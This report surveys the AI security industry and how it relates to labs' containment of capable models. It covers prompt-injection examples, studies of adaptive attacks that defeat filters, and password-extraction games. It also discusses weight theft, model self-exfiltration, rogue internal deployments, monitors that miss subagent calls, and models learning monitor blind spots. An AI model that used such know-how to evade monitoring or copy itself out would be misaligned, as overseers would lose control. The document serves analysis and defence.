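# Commercial demand for AI security and the containment of highly capable AI models

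## What companies buy and what containment requires

Enterprise AI security companies sell products that protect organisations using language models, such as banks, retailers and hospitals, from attacks, leaks and breaches of rules. These products check what employees type into chatbots, filter the models' answers and keep records for auditors. Containment, by contrast, is a task for frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models. It means keeping a highly capable model, its weights and its actions within the systems and permissions that the lab has set, so that no outsider can steal the model and the model cannot copy itself elsewhere or act beyond the lab's control.

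Commercial AI security and the containment of highly capable models share engineers, techniques and vocabulary, and a startup that begins with one kind of customer can move to the other. Banks and retailers might therefore pay for skills that AI labs later need, or they might equally keep the people who have those skills busy securing chatbots. The outcome depends on what these customers buy, which depends on what they stand to lose.

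### Prompt injection and guardrails

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the customer's question and any web page or email it has to read as text in the same input. In a prompt injection attack, someone, often a third party, places text in that input that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. For example, if a company lets an AI assistant read incoming email, a stranger can send a message that contains, among ordinary sentences, an instruction to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address, and the assistant may follow it.

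*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), traces prompt injection to developers who combine their own instructions with untrusted content and then treat the model's response as if a firm boundary separated the two. Current models enforce no such boundary. In SQL injection, an older attack, somebody types a database command into a form field meant for data and the database runs it. Programmers learned to stop that by keeping commands and data apart. They may never be able to fix prompt injection completely, and the NCSC advises concentrating on reducing the damage, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*.

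Vendors can keep selling protection against a flaw that nobody can remove for good. One standard product is the guardrail, a filter (usually a smaller model) that screens an AI system's inputs or outputs. If a guardrail detects the order to forward the invoices, it blocks the message before the assistant acts on it. If the attacker finds wording that the filter misses, the company has to rely on other limits on the assistant, such as requiring a person to approve any email to an outside address.

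OWASP, a foundation whose rankings of software flaws many security teams work from, keeps a list of risks for software built on language models that gives a fair picture of what these customers worry about. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* describes the 2026 edition. Prompt injection ranks first, disclosure of sensitive information second, and excessive agency third. Excessive agency is the harm an AI system can do when its owner has given it more tools or permissions than its job needs. Poisoned data, uncontrolled consumption of computing resources and misinformation rank lower. None of the ten entries covers the theft of a model's weights, which is reasonable in a list for firms that mostly build on other people's models. Excessive agency is the closest to containment, because a company that wants to keep its own agent within its permissions faces the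 lab's problem on a smaller scale.

Most of the security that companies buy protects against anyone who can send an email or put up a web page. The victim is the company itself, which loses data or money or has to explain itself to a regulator. It can roughly estimate the cost of that loss and act to prevent it.

### Three ways a lab can lose control of a model

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them and enough computers can run it. *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with the director of the Meselson Center at RAND, an American research institute, about why this makes weights so attractive to thieves. Nevo cited estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to run a finished model on 1,000 tokens (words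 or pieces of words). Those models are old now, but the ratio still matters because a thief skips nearly all of the cost. The thief also escapes most of the developer's defences, since the lab can monitor how a model is used only on its own servers, and a thief can train a stolen copy to stop refusing dangerous requests.

Theft by outsiders is the most familiar containment failure. The thieves may be criminals, rivals or states, and they often work through someone inside. Nevo illustrated the insider problem with a lab where 50 employees can read the weights, and the head of the lab is 98% confident that each of them won't leak. If the employees decide independently, the chance that at least one leaks the weights is nearly two in three. RAND grades defences by the attackers they are meant to stop, from amateurs at Security Level 1 (SL1) to the most capable states at SL5. The lab can help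 prevent theft by cutting the number of people and machines with access. The operator of the data centre can also help, as can the makers of the chips and software inside it. Nevo said in 2024 that these chips and software were less secure than other computing infrastructure.

In self-exfiltration, a model copies its own weights to computers outside the lab. As with theft, a copy then runs where the developer cannot supervise it. But the defender has to plan for a different opponent, because a thief must find a way in, while a model that works as an engineer inside the lab may already have an account, some computing power and a legitimate reason to handle the files. Again, only the lab and whoever runs its data centre can stop the copy from leaving. A cloud company elsewhere might notice that it is renting machines to a customer that is not a person, but only after the weights have left the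 lab.

The remaining failure can happen without the model leaving the lab. An AI agent, which is a model that carries out tasks by using tools and running programs, could start more copies of itself on the lab's own machines and hide them from the lab's monitors. Such copies are a rogue deployment. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* uses that term for every deployment that lacks the developer's safety measures, including stolen and self-copied models, and counts employees and hackers among those who might start one inside the lab. This section treats the narrower, internal case separately because only the lab, which owns the machines, grants the permissions and keeps the logs, can detect or prevent it.

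The best public evidence on how likely this is comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how each company used and monitored them. It concluded that agents inside the four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them robust against serious efforts to find and stop them. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. METR disclosed weaknesses in the arrangement: a company could have dropped out without public notice, and each could withhold non-public information about itself.

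Outsiders have little evidence beyond such exercises. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that developers do not disclose what fraction of their internal agents' activity they monitor. It also describes a METR assessment inside Anthropic, which found that the company's monitoring missed calls made by subagents, the helpers that an agent starts to do part of its work. A security firm could sell a product that addresses this gap to a lab, but not to a bank that uses the lab's models.

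*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of recent AI incidents, uses "containment" to mean the organisational, technical and institutional controls that surround an agent, its target and the setting. It borrows three roles from crime prevention research. A handler controls the potential offender, a guardian protects the target, and a place manager controls the setting. In each of the failures above, the lab can act as the model's handler, and it shares the role of place manager with the data centre operator. An ordinary company can act as guardian of its own network if an escaped or stolen model attacks it. That protection is worth buying and limits the harm, but it does not stop the model from escaping or being stolen.

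Most enterprises have no model weights to protect. They rent access to a model by sending text to servers run by the developer or a cloud company and receiving text back. The weights stay on those servers, so the customer cannot buy security for them. Some companies run models on their own machines, often open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Stealing an unmodified copy of one of these gains a thief nothing. If the company has trained its copy further on private data, the weights may be worth guarding, though mainly to protect that data.

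Customers can put pressure on the labs by asking for evidence of good security before they sign a contract. They have a selfish reason to ask, because their own documents pass through the labs' servers. But that evidence may not show that a lab can contain its models, since a lab can keep customers' documents safe and still have no idea what its own agents are doing.

### Gartner's count of the market

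In August 2026, the research firm Gartner (2026) forecast that the market for securing AI would be worth $2.835 billion in 2026, $4.783 billion in 2027 and almost $7.7 billion in 2028. These figures cover software and platforms that help organisations use AI safely, responsibly and in line with regulations. Tarre (2026) explains in *Gartner sees securing AI market hit USD $4.8bn in 2027* that this includes tools that protect AI models, applications and internal use, but excludes security products that use AI to catch ordinary threats.

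| Segment | 2026 ($m) | 2027 ($m) | Growth in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI application security | 508 | 851 | 67.5% |
| AI usage control | 433 | 749 | 73.0% |
| AI governance platforms | 275 | 462 | 68.0% |
| AI gateways | 251 | 429 | 70.9% |
| Other | 1,368 | 2,292 | 67.5% |
| Total | 2,835 | 4,783 | 68.7% |

The segment names are trade terms, and their boundaries are somewhat loose. Application security, which includes guardrails, protects the AI software that a company builds or runs. Usage control governs which AI services employees may use and what they may paste into them. Governance platforms keep an inventory of a company's AI systems and the documents that show compliance. Gateways route a company's requests to models so that the company can log them, limit them and see what they cost.

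The four named segments all cover spending that helps organisations use AI, and none covers containment. Companies may still be spending money on containment. "Other" makes up 48% of the forecast for 2027, and Gartner's release does not itemise it. It could include tools that protect weights, which would fit the definition. Containment work that a lab assigns to its own engineers would not appear in a market forecast, because the lab makes no purchase.

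Spending on AI security is small compared with spending on AI itself or on information security as a whole. In July, Gartner (2026) forecast that customers would spend $64 billion on AI models and platforms in 2026. At that level, security spending would be a little over four cents for each dollar spent on the AI. The growth rate in the August release implies that the market for securing AI was about $1.5 billion in 2025, less than 1% of the $213 billion that Gartner (2025) forecast for all information security that year.

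Gartner also says large vendors are likely to keep their lead in governance platforms and gateways, which often extend systems they already sell. Startups are crowding into application security and usage control, and Gartner expects larger security companies to buy many of them. A founder can learn from the forecast where the customers are and who may eventually buy her company, but she would find no reason in it to approach a frontier lab.

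### What a buyer has reason to pay

A model from the economics of security helps to explain why the money falls where it does. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information. Let λ be the loss from a breach, t the probability that someone attempts one, and v the probability that the attempt succeeds if the firm adds no further security. Writing L for tλ, the firm's expected loss is vL. If it spends z on security, the probability of success falls from v to S(z, v), and the net benefit is

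[v − S(z, v)] L − z.

The firm should keep spending until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb assume that every dollar makes the information safer, but by less than the dollar before, and that no amount of spending makes vulnerable information perfectly safe. Those assumptions already imply that the best budget is smaller than the expected loss.

One of their parameter settings shows how much smaller the best level of spending can be than the expected loss. With L at $400,000, an attack is certain to succeed if the firm spends nothing, and spending z lowers the chance of success to 1/(1 + z/$100,000). The first $100,000 halves the chance, saving $200,000 of expected loss. A second $100,000 would lower the chance from a half to a third and save only about $67,000, less than it cost. The firm does best to stop at $100,000, a quarter of the loss it would expect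 if it spent nothing.

Gordon and Loeb prove that, for two broad families of curves, the best budget never exceeds 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss, and in many cases it is well below that.

The following two examples apply the ceiling to invented figures. A company runs a 10% risk of a data leak that would cost it $20 million. Its expected loss is $2 million, so it has reason to spend at most $736,000 on prevention. A lab worth $1 billion runs a 0.1% risk that its model, once stolen or out of control, will cause a disaster costing $50 billion. The expected harm is $50 million, 25 times that of the leak, and would justify spending up to $18.4 million. But the lab's owners can lose only the $1 billion the lab is worth, so their own expected loss is $1 million. That lowers the ceiling on their spending to $368,000, half the first company's ceiling.

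The missing $49 billion is an external loss, meaning harm that falls on people other than the buyer, so the buyer does not count it when deciding what to pay. Even though each buyer in the example weighs its own losses correctly, the total they pay is far too low for everyone else.

Gordon and Loeb say, however, that their model is not meant for cases in which a loss could be catastrophic. They assume a risk-neutral firm, one that treats a small chance of a huge loss exactly like a certain loss of the same average size, and they regard that as unrealistic when the firm's survival is at stake. Owners who fear ruin would pay more than $368,000 to avoid it, but they would still consider only their own billion-dollar loss. The example therefore shows the direction of the gap more reliably than its size.

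The 37% figure also does not hold for all curves. Gordon and Loeb proved it only for particular families and left the others open. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed a case within their assumptions in which the best budget is close to 50% of the expected loss. By dropping a technical condition on the smoothness of the curve, he raised it to nearly 100%. His examples start from threats that a firm can remove entirely if it spends enough, which makes it worthwhile to spend much more. The ratio of fifty to one between what the full harm would justify and what the lab would spend stays the same as long as the same percentage applies to both, because it comes from the losses that the buyer ignores. At 100%, the lab would spend up to $1 million, while the full harm would justify $50 million.

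Other assumptions matter more for containment. Gordon and Loeb assume that a firm can buy security in small increments with no fixed cost. If the first useful measure is a specially built facility, a budget of $368,000 may be too small to buy any protection. In one of their families of curves, the best budget is zero when information is extremely vulnerable, because the attacker will probably succeed anyway and each dollar reduces that chance too little to be worth spending. With one choice of parameters, this happens once the attacker's chance of success passes about 70%. A company may reason the same way if it expects a determined state to get in whatever it does.

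The gap in the example also depends on the lab's size. If the lab were worth more than $50 billion, its owners could in principle bear the entire loss, and the gap would then depend on whether anyone could make them pay. Labs also have private reasons to guard their weights, which are expensive to produce and which a rival could use. That gives them a stronger commercial motive to prevent theft than to look for a rogue deployment that has so far done them no visible harm. Nobody has a dependable estimate of the probability that the example sets at 0.1%, and Gordon and Loeb concede that even for ordinary breaches there is no simple way to find the probabilities.

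Security is worth paying for only if it lowers the chance of a breach. If a bank rents its model from a lab, nothing it installs on its own network changes the chance that somebody steals the lab's weights. The term in brackets is therefore zero, and so is the bank's best budget, however badly the theft would hurt it. External loss explains why a lab may spend too little on containment, but its customers spend nothing on it because nothing they could buy would make the theft less likely.

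### Four questions for each case

Judging whether a product, company or law draws security firms toward containment requires asking who pays, whose loss the purchase prevents, and who the assumed attacker is. The same monitoring software can be sold to a bank or a lab, and the customer who pays decides what the vendor builds next. A buyer who protects only itself will stop spending on security long before the public would want it to. A filter designed for email from strangers may be useless against a foreign intelligence service or a model that already has an account on the system.

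The last question is what carries over from commercial work to containment. This could be code that a lab could run, engineers it could hire, or methods that would still work against a far more capable model. The buyer's awareness of the containment problem and the seller's emphasis on it are not reliable guides to how much carries over.

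## Prompt-injection filters and the firms that sold them

Lakera, a startup based in Zurich and San Francisco, sold companies protection against prompt injection. Former AI specialists from Google and Meta founded it in 2021. It employed about 70 people in September 2025, when the Israeli security company Check Point agreed to buy it, according to Ynetnews' *Check Point acquires Lakera for $300 million to bolster AI security features*.

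Lakera collected much of its data through a game called Gandalf, which it put online in May 2023. Players try to make a language model reveal a password contained in its instructions. Each level adds a different or stronger defence. A player who enters the right password moves up, so Lakera learns which prompts worked without anyone having to judge them. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Lakera's own researchers, reports that more than a million players had sent over 40 million prompts and password guesses. Unlike a list of famous attacks, these records show what people try next when their first idea fails.

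CyberScoop's *Check Point acquires AI security firm Lakera* describes Lakera's two main products. Lakera Red tests a customer's AI system before launch by attacking it, and Lakera Guard filters the system's traffic once it is in use. Lakera's *AI Agent Security Data Sheet* includes a testimonial from an unnamed digital bank with more than 115 million customers, which praises the filter's accuracy, speed and support for Portuguese and Spanish. The bank also mentions sophisticated fraud attempts in some of its markets. Like most buyers of enterprise AI security, it is paying to avoid its own losses.

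### How a guardrail screens one request

Lakera's filter is now part of the Check Point AI Guardrails product line, and Check Point's *Guard API Endpoint* explains to developers how the filter works. Suppose again that an assistant reading an employee's email finds a stranger's instruction to forward the last ten invoices.

The company's software sends the guardrail a copy of the conversation with every message labeled. The guardrail does not screen the developer's instructions, which are labeled "system". It screens the employee's request as user input and the email, which the assistant fetched with a tool, as untrusted content. If the assistant has prepared a command to send the invoices, the guardrail screens that command as an action of the agent. The company decides in advance which detectors to run, such as those for prompt attacks or data leaks.

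If any detector finds a threat, the guardrail flags the exchange to the company's software, which must then block the command, warn the employee or alert the security team. The guardrail also has a monitoring mode, in which it logs what it detects but never signals the software to act. Check Point suggests that customers start in this mode to learn how often the detectors would have interrupted ordinary work.

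The guardrail screens only the latest exchange and uses earlier messages as context, so the software has to call it at each step the agent takes. If a developer calls it only when the employee types something, it won't screen the email.

False alarms limit how strict a guardrail can be. Encoded images, long random strings and harmless instructions in the wrong place can all trigger a filter because they resemble attacks. Check Point says customers typically see a false-positive rate below 0.5%, at production scale and after calibration. Suppose a bank's assistants handle a million messages a day, 100 of which are attacks. A filter that catches 98% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.5% of everything else will still raise about 5,100 alarms a day, of which only 98 are real. A stricter setting would catch more attacks, but it would also interrupt more customers with legitimate requests.

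### What a detection rate of 98% means

Lakera claimed to detect more than 98% of attacks in under 50 milliseconds. ITPro's *Check Point buys Lakera to secure the full enterprise AI lifecycle* says the product "has been shown to deliver" this detection rate, but names no test. Rivals advertise similar numbers, and Lasso's *Intent Security for Agentic Anomalies* claims 99.83% accuracy.

Attackers can try more than once, so small chances add up as they did in Nevo's example of the 50 employees who could read a lab's weights. If the filter misses each attempt independently with probability p, at least one of n attempts gets past it with probability

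1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64% after 50 attempts and 87% after 100. If Lasso's figure is a detection rate, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 400 attempts, which a program could make in minutes.

An attempt that gets past the filter can still fail, because the model may ignore the instruction. Attempts are also not really independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal will improve, but sending nearly the same text each time will probably keep failing.

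Defenders can also learn from earlier attempts. Pfister and colleagues tested a simple way to do this, ending a session once the filter has flagged a certain number of prompts. In the arithmetic above, an attacker who is shut out after three flagged attempts succeeds only about 6% of the time, but using 17 accounts brings the chance of success back up to 64%.

Their evidence comes from a version of Gandalf that ran for five weeks in autumn 2024, randomly assigned players to different models and tasks, and collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 users. The hardest level combined a check for forbidden words, a second model call that judged the exchange, and detailed instructions telling the model what not to reveal. Players reached this level only after beating each of the three defences separately, but only 2.9% to 6.4% of them beat the combination, depending on the task. Ending the session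 after three flags stopped 75% of the attacks that got past the combined defence when it judged each prompt separately.

The researchers built these defences for the game, so the results do not measure Lakera Guard. The results also come from people whose only goal was to get a password. Ending a session works best against somebody who attacks a chatbot from a single account. In the email example, the guardrail would end the employee's session, but the stranger never opens one and can write from a new address every time.

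### A study of attackers who adapt

Developers often test defences on a fixed collection of known attacks. Those attacks targeted other systems, so a high score is weak evidence that a filter will stop an attacker who studies it. The Gandalf paper, by researchers at Lakera, also warns that such tests give an overly optimistic picture.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured the size of the difference by testing 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts by a user to get forbidden content out of a model. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, largely followed each defence's original evaluation but replaced its fixed attacks with methods that revised each attempt based on the last one. They also gave the attackers plenty of computing power. Some methods were automated, and more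 than 500 people took part in an online competition to break defences by hand.

The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. Together, the human competitors succeeded in every scenario they faced. The researchers also ran an automated search on a selection of these scenarios, and it succeeded in 69% of them.

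Four of the defences were filters of the kind that Lakera sells. Automated attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them: PromptGuard, Google's Model Armor, and a detector from Protect AI, a startup that Palo Alto Networks had bought that summer. They succeeded 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard.

The study did not test Lakera Guard. It also gave its automated attackers more help than most real attackers would get, because after each attempt they learned whether the filter had flagged it and with what confidence score. An attacker who emails a stranger's AI assistant rarely learns either. The study examined whether a determined attacker could succeed, but did not establish how much time and money that would take.

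They still recommend filters as a limited part of a wider defence, because filters are easy to install and stop some unskilled or opportunistic attackers. If those attackers cause most of a company's losses, a filter may well be worth its price, but having one would be a poor reason to let an agent make payments unsupervised.

### Schulhoff's attack on the industry

Sander Schulhoff reaches a much harsher conclusion in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*. He was one of the main contributors to the adaptive-attack study and runs HackAPrompt, a competition series whose first round collected more than 600,000 prompt attacks.

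He objects first to the way vendors sell. In his account, which he admits is somewhat speculative, a vendor runs its automated testing tool on a company's chatbot, finds alarming failures and offers a guardrail as the cure. But every current model fails such tests, so the customer learns almost nothing about its own system. The guardrail scores well because it is tested on old attacks. In his competitions, guardrails slowed participants slightly but did not make them give up. He concludes that guardrails fail to protect buyers and probably make them overconfident. A company that gives an agent access to customer records because it believes the filter will catch nearly everything may end up less safe than if it had bought nothing.

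His argument from the number of possible prompts is weaker than his others. He puts that number at a one followed by a million zeroes for GPT-5 and points out that nobody could test a filter on more than a tiny fraction of them. But spam filters are useful even though nobody has tested them on every possible email. A filter's usefulness depends on how quickly an attacker can find a prompt that gets past it, and the adaptive-attack study is far better evidence of that than the number of possible prompts.

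Schulhoff advises companies to rely on ordinary security by giving an AI system access only to the data it needs, running any code it writes in isolation, and hiring somebody who understands how models fail. He thinks a chatbot without access to tools or private data needs no guardrail, because a user who wants harmful text can get it elsewhere. He does see value in products for monitoring, compliance and governance, and possibly in very narrow filters, such as one that stops a chatbot from discussing competitors.

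He has a commercial interest in this advice, since a customer who gave up on guardrails and looked for an expert might hire him. He sells courses in attacking and securing AI systems, along with private testing and consulting for companies, and his essay ends by advertising them. His main evidence is stronger than his word alone, because he published it with researchers from three labs. Even so, he has been wrong about at least one defence, CaMeL, which limits what an agent can do after reading untrusted text. In February 2026 he added a note saying that he had mischaracterised CaMeL and that the attack he had described does not work against it.

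The vendors' best answer is that a guardrail is only one layer of protection. Darktrace's *When guardrails break* lists guardrails beside tight permissions, testing and limits on autonomy, and argues that companies also need to monitor how their AI behaves. Darktrace sells such monitoring. Before Schulhoff's essay appeared, Lakera's researchers had published data supporting the use of several layers in the Gandalf paper. They ran the same attacks against three defences, and only 14.5% of the attacks were blocked by all three, so each defence caught some that another missed.

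But Nasr and colleagues also attacked combinations of filters and got through them. More layers should make an attack slower and more expensive, and for many companies that is enough. Nothing in the study suggests that they will stop an attacker who has the resources to keep trying.

### Sales to security platforms

Large security companies were eager to buy these startups despite the filters' weaknesses. Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* counts eight purchases in 18 months, worth more than $2 billion. Forrester says the buyers wanted talent and a faster route to market, and above all did not want to be the only large vendor with nothing to offer in AI security. These reasons could apply even to a filter that a determined attacker could defeat, so the prices are poor evidence that the products work.

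| Startup | Buyer | Reported price | Status of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | $650 million | Reports differ |
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | About $500 million | Estimate |
| Lakera | Check Point | About $300 million | Estimate |
| Pangea | CrowdStrike | $260 million | Not marked as an estimate |
| CalypsoAI | F5 | $180 million | Not marked as an estimate |

Zacks' *PANW's AI Threat Defense Expands* gives a price of $700 million for Protect AI. The figure for Lakera may be further off. Neither company disclosed a price when Check Point (2025) announced the deal on 16 September 2025. In its fourth-quarter results, Check Point (2026) put the cost at about $190 million in net cash. Both Lakera figures could be right, since net cash usually excludes cash the acquired company already held and any payment in shares. At $190 million, Check Point paid about $2.7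 million per Lakera employee.

A security platform that buys a startup may close its research team, fund it better or have it serve different customers. Check Point planned to make Lakera's Zurich office its global centre for AI security research, so it appears to have bought the startup for more than its product.

The company's later products give some indication of its direction. In June 2026, Check Point's *AI Agent Security Early Access* (2026) introduced software that lists the AI agents a company has built on services such as Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Copilot Studio and rates the risk of each. Lakera's *Agent Behavior Defense* describes a trial version of a detector for dangerous agent actions, "whatever the cause: manipulation, hallucination, or overreach". That wording matters because it includes dangerous actions that no outsider told the agent to take. Check Point has also bought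 more companies in this area. Globes' *Check Point buys 3 Israeli startups for over $150m* reports that in February 2026 it bought Cyata, a startup of about 20 people whose software tracks what AI agents inside a company have permission to do.

Lakera's customers had already drawn its researchers toward protecting companies' agents before the sale, so the sale probably did not pull them away from containment. The Gandalf paper covers attacks on chatbots and ends by calling for new defences for agents. It does not deal with stolen weights or a model that works against its developer. Product documentation is thin evidence of the sale's effect, because it does not show which projects the researchers dropped or who left.

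The other buyers had similar plans. RTTNews' *Palo Alto Networks Finalizes Acquisition Of Protect AI* (2025) reports that Protect AI's team and technology would go into Prisma AIRS, Palo Alto's platform for securing companies' AI. Orrick's *AI Security Pioneer Protect AI To Be Acquired by Palo Alto Networks* (2025), a notice from the law firm that advised the startup, quotes a Palo Alto executive promising products for "customers' current needs". Forrester says that Cisco bought Robust Intelligence to validate AI models, CrowdStrike bought Pangea to extend its threat-detection software, and F5 bought CalypsoAI to add AI defences to its application security products. These were the plans at the time, and the teams may have done other work since. Still, a researcher at one of these companies who wanted to work on stolen weights would have to explain which customers would pay for the result,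 and very few of Check Point's more than 100,000 customers train frontier models.

### Promptfoo's sale to OpenAI

On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo, a startup that makes an open-source tool for testing AI applications before launch. Its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, confirmed the agreement in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* and said that the company had grown to 23 people and that teams at more than a quarter of the Fortune 500 used its tool.

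The price OpenAI agreed to pay for Promptfoo is not public, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026). Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) cites a $119 million valuation from a 2025 funding round, which may be quite different from the price.

OpenAI said it bought Promptfoo so that companies building and running AI agents on its Frontier platform could use Promptfoo's technology to test their agents and keep records for auditors. The customers are again developers who build on AI models, and the announcement does not mention containing OpenAI's own highly capable models. In June, OpenAI began winding down Evals, its own testing product, and recommended that developers switch to Promptfoo (OpenAI, 2026).

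Promptfoo's engineers have a route to containment work that Lakera's engineers lack. Webster and D'Angelo wrote that OpenAI would give them access to research on models and the systems that run them, and that they would build their technology into both. An engineer who tests customers' agents could move to a team that tests OpenAI's own, possibly without anyone outside the company hearing of it. OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo makes such moves easier, but it is not evidence that any have happened.

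### Using these filters for containment

A prompt-injection filter protects a model, and the company using it, from outsiders. In containment, the lab also has to plan for the model itself being the attacker, which undermines some of the assumptions behind the filter.

One of these assumptions is that the system message is safe. Check Point's guardrail does not screen it, which a bank can accept because its own developers wrote the message. Inside a lab, an agent may start a subagent and write its instructions. If those instructions go into the system message, the agent that the lab is guarding against has written the one part of the conversation that the filter skips. A lab could screen the system message too, but it would have to rethink which text to trust throughout the system.

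A model working inside a lab may also have far more chances to learn than an outside attacker. It might run thousands of tasks and see which actions the monitor blocked, much as the automated attackers in the study learned from the filter's outputs. It may even have helped write the monitor's code.

In another respect the lab has an advantage over the bank, because an outsider attacking a bank's assistant needs only one message to get through, while a model trying to copy its weights out would probably need several forbidden steps. A lab that caught one of them could shut down every copy and investigate. If the model needs ten steps and the monitor has a 20% chance of catching each, the lab catches at least one 89% of the time, assuming the steps are independent. That is again a generous assumption, because a model that had found a blind spot in the monitor could use it for all ten steps.

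The method behind Gandalf may therefore be more useful to a lab than the filters it produced. The game gives attackers a clear goal, lets them learn from failure and records success without relying on anyone's opinion. A lab could test its monitors the same way, with a capable model as the player and a forbidden but harmless action in place of the password. Engineers who have run such tests for banks would already know much of what the lab needs.

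Labs also use filtering to stop people from misusing their models. For example, they screen questions and answers for help with biological or chemical weapons, using software that works much like a guardrail at a bank. The lab pays for this filtering, and most of the harm it prevents would fall on other people. Schulhoff thinks this job is easier than protecting an agent, because a developer can tell a model never to discuss how to make a bomb, whereas an email assistant has to send some emails and refuse to send others. He also argues that only the lab can do it, because a user refused by one company's chatbot can go directly to the underlying model.

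The adaptive-attack study leaves some doubt about how well such filters resist attacks. Its attacks broke two jailbreak defences in 98% and 100% of attempts, but neither defence was a separate filter. The study also tested four filters, but only against prompt injection.

If misuse filters work, engineers from companies like Lakera can protect the public with the skills they already have. But these filters are built to screen messages that outsiders send to the lab's servers, and a stolen copy of the model runs without them.

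## Software that supervises companies' AI agents

Guardrails like Lakera's mostly check text. A newer group of startups sells runtime agent security, which is software that checks and logs what an agent does with its tools while it works, such as which files it opens, which programs it runs and where it sends data. The software can also block these actions. It is the closest thing to containment that ordinary companies buy, because it supervises the agent itself.

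Companies want software that supervises their AI agents because they have given those agents permission to do things that matter. *Straiker Raises $64M Series A to Secure the Agentic Workforce* (Shah and Kurupati, 2026) cites a Reuters report on attackers who manipulated Meta's AI support agent into changing the email addresses on users' accounts. The attackers took over more than 20,000 Instagram accounts without breaking into Meta's core systems, because the agent already had permission to change the addresses. Shah and Kurupati founded Straiker, one of the startups that sell protection against such attacks.

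An agent can also cost its owner money when nobody attacks it. Fortune (2026) reports that a customer of Runlayer, a startup that has raised $42 million, found that an agent had spent the customer's entire annual budget for AI computing in one weekend. Buyers of runtime security therefore have a financial interest in preventing harm that an agent does without any outsider telling it to, a problem that labs also face.

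### Six startups and what they disclose

Onyx Security's chief executive states the motive closest to containment of any founder in this market. In *Introducing Onyx Security*, Bar Kogan (2026) writes that the company grew out of a question he kept thinking about after ChatGPT came out, which was how people stay in control when something smarter than them runs the things they depend on. Onyx's main product, the Guardian Agent, oversees a customer's other agents. It can block an action, ask a person to approve it, narrow what the agent may do or steer it toward something safer. According to its launch announcement (Onyx Security, 2026), the company also offers help with costs and response times, and lets executives set and track goals for AI adoption. Adoption goals have little to do with Bar Kogan's question, but large companies will presumably pay for help with them.

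When Rein Security launched in January 2026, it called itself an application security company and listed AI agents as one of the things it could protect (Rein Security, 2026). By June it was selling a platform built for agents (Rein Security, *Rein Enables The Next Wave of Enterprise AI Agents*, 2026). Both announcements name the insurer Lemonade as a customer. Rein's software runs as a "sidecar", a small program beside the agent's own. *Rein Security raises $25M to rein in insecure AI agents* (Wheatley, 2026) explains that the software follows the agent's prompts, calls to other software and database access, and learns what is normal for that agent.

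AIR (2026) describes its product as a firewall for agents that screens instructions, tools and data before they enter the agent's context, the text the model works from. Much of this material comes from add-ons, such as skills (packaged instructions for a kind of task) and servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to find and call tools. AIR says that more than 17,800 public add-ons, with 6.7 million installations in total, relied on untrusted outside sources for instructions. Checking an add-on once is not enough, because a maintainer can rewrite a skill months after it passes review, as SiliconANGLE's *AIR Security launches with $50M to build a firewall for AI agents* (2026) points out.

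Capsule and Kontext are much smaller. Capsule uses small language models to judge an agent's actions before they finish, according to Help Net Security's *Capsule Security debuts with $7 million funding to secure AI agent behavior*. Capsule's researchers also found a critical prompt-injection flaw in Microsoft Copilot Studio, a service for building agents. The flaw has since been patched, which benefits everyone who uses the service, including those who don't pay Capsule. Kontext checks coding and office agents when they ask to use a tool, and has raised $4 million, according to Tech.eu.

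| Startup | Total funding | Customers and growth, by its own account | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straiker | $85 million | Fortune 500 companies and frontier labs; annualised revenue up more than 15-fold in under a year | Shah and Kurupati |
| AIR | $50 million | More than 20 companies, about a quarter of them large | SiliconANGLE |
| Onyx | $40 million | Several Fortune 500 companies | Onyx Security |
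| Rein | $35 million | Lemonade, Dun & Bradstreet, Flex and Swimlane; revenue up eightfold since January 2026 | The Paypers |
| Capsule | $7 million | None named | Help Net Security |
| Kontext | $4 million | None named | Tech.eu |

The six have raised about $221 million in total, and investors are funding others. Metinko (2026), in *Raindrop raises $35 million to monitor agents*, connects Raindrop's funding to worries about rogue agents. Funding shows what investors expect, but there is much less evidence of sales. Straiker and Rein both report growth without giving the revenue they started from. A startup whose annual revenue rose from $100,000 to $1.5 million could report a fifteenfold increase. Straiker probably sells more than that, since Shah and Kurupati (2026), in *Straiker Becomes Fastest-Growing Agentic-First AI Security Company*, mention several deals worth six or seven figures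 each.

### One tool call, from request to log

A tool call is an agent's request to use other software. In *What Is AI Agent Runtime Authorization?*, Kontext co-founder Ernstberger explains the check with the example of a customer-support agent that has a valid login for Salesforce, where its company keeps customer records. When a customer asks about an open invoice, the agent requests access to read that customer's record.

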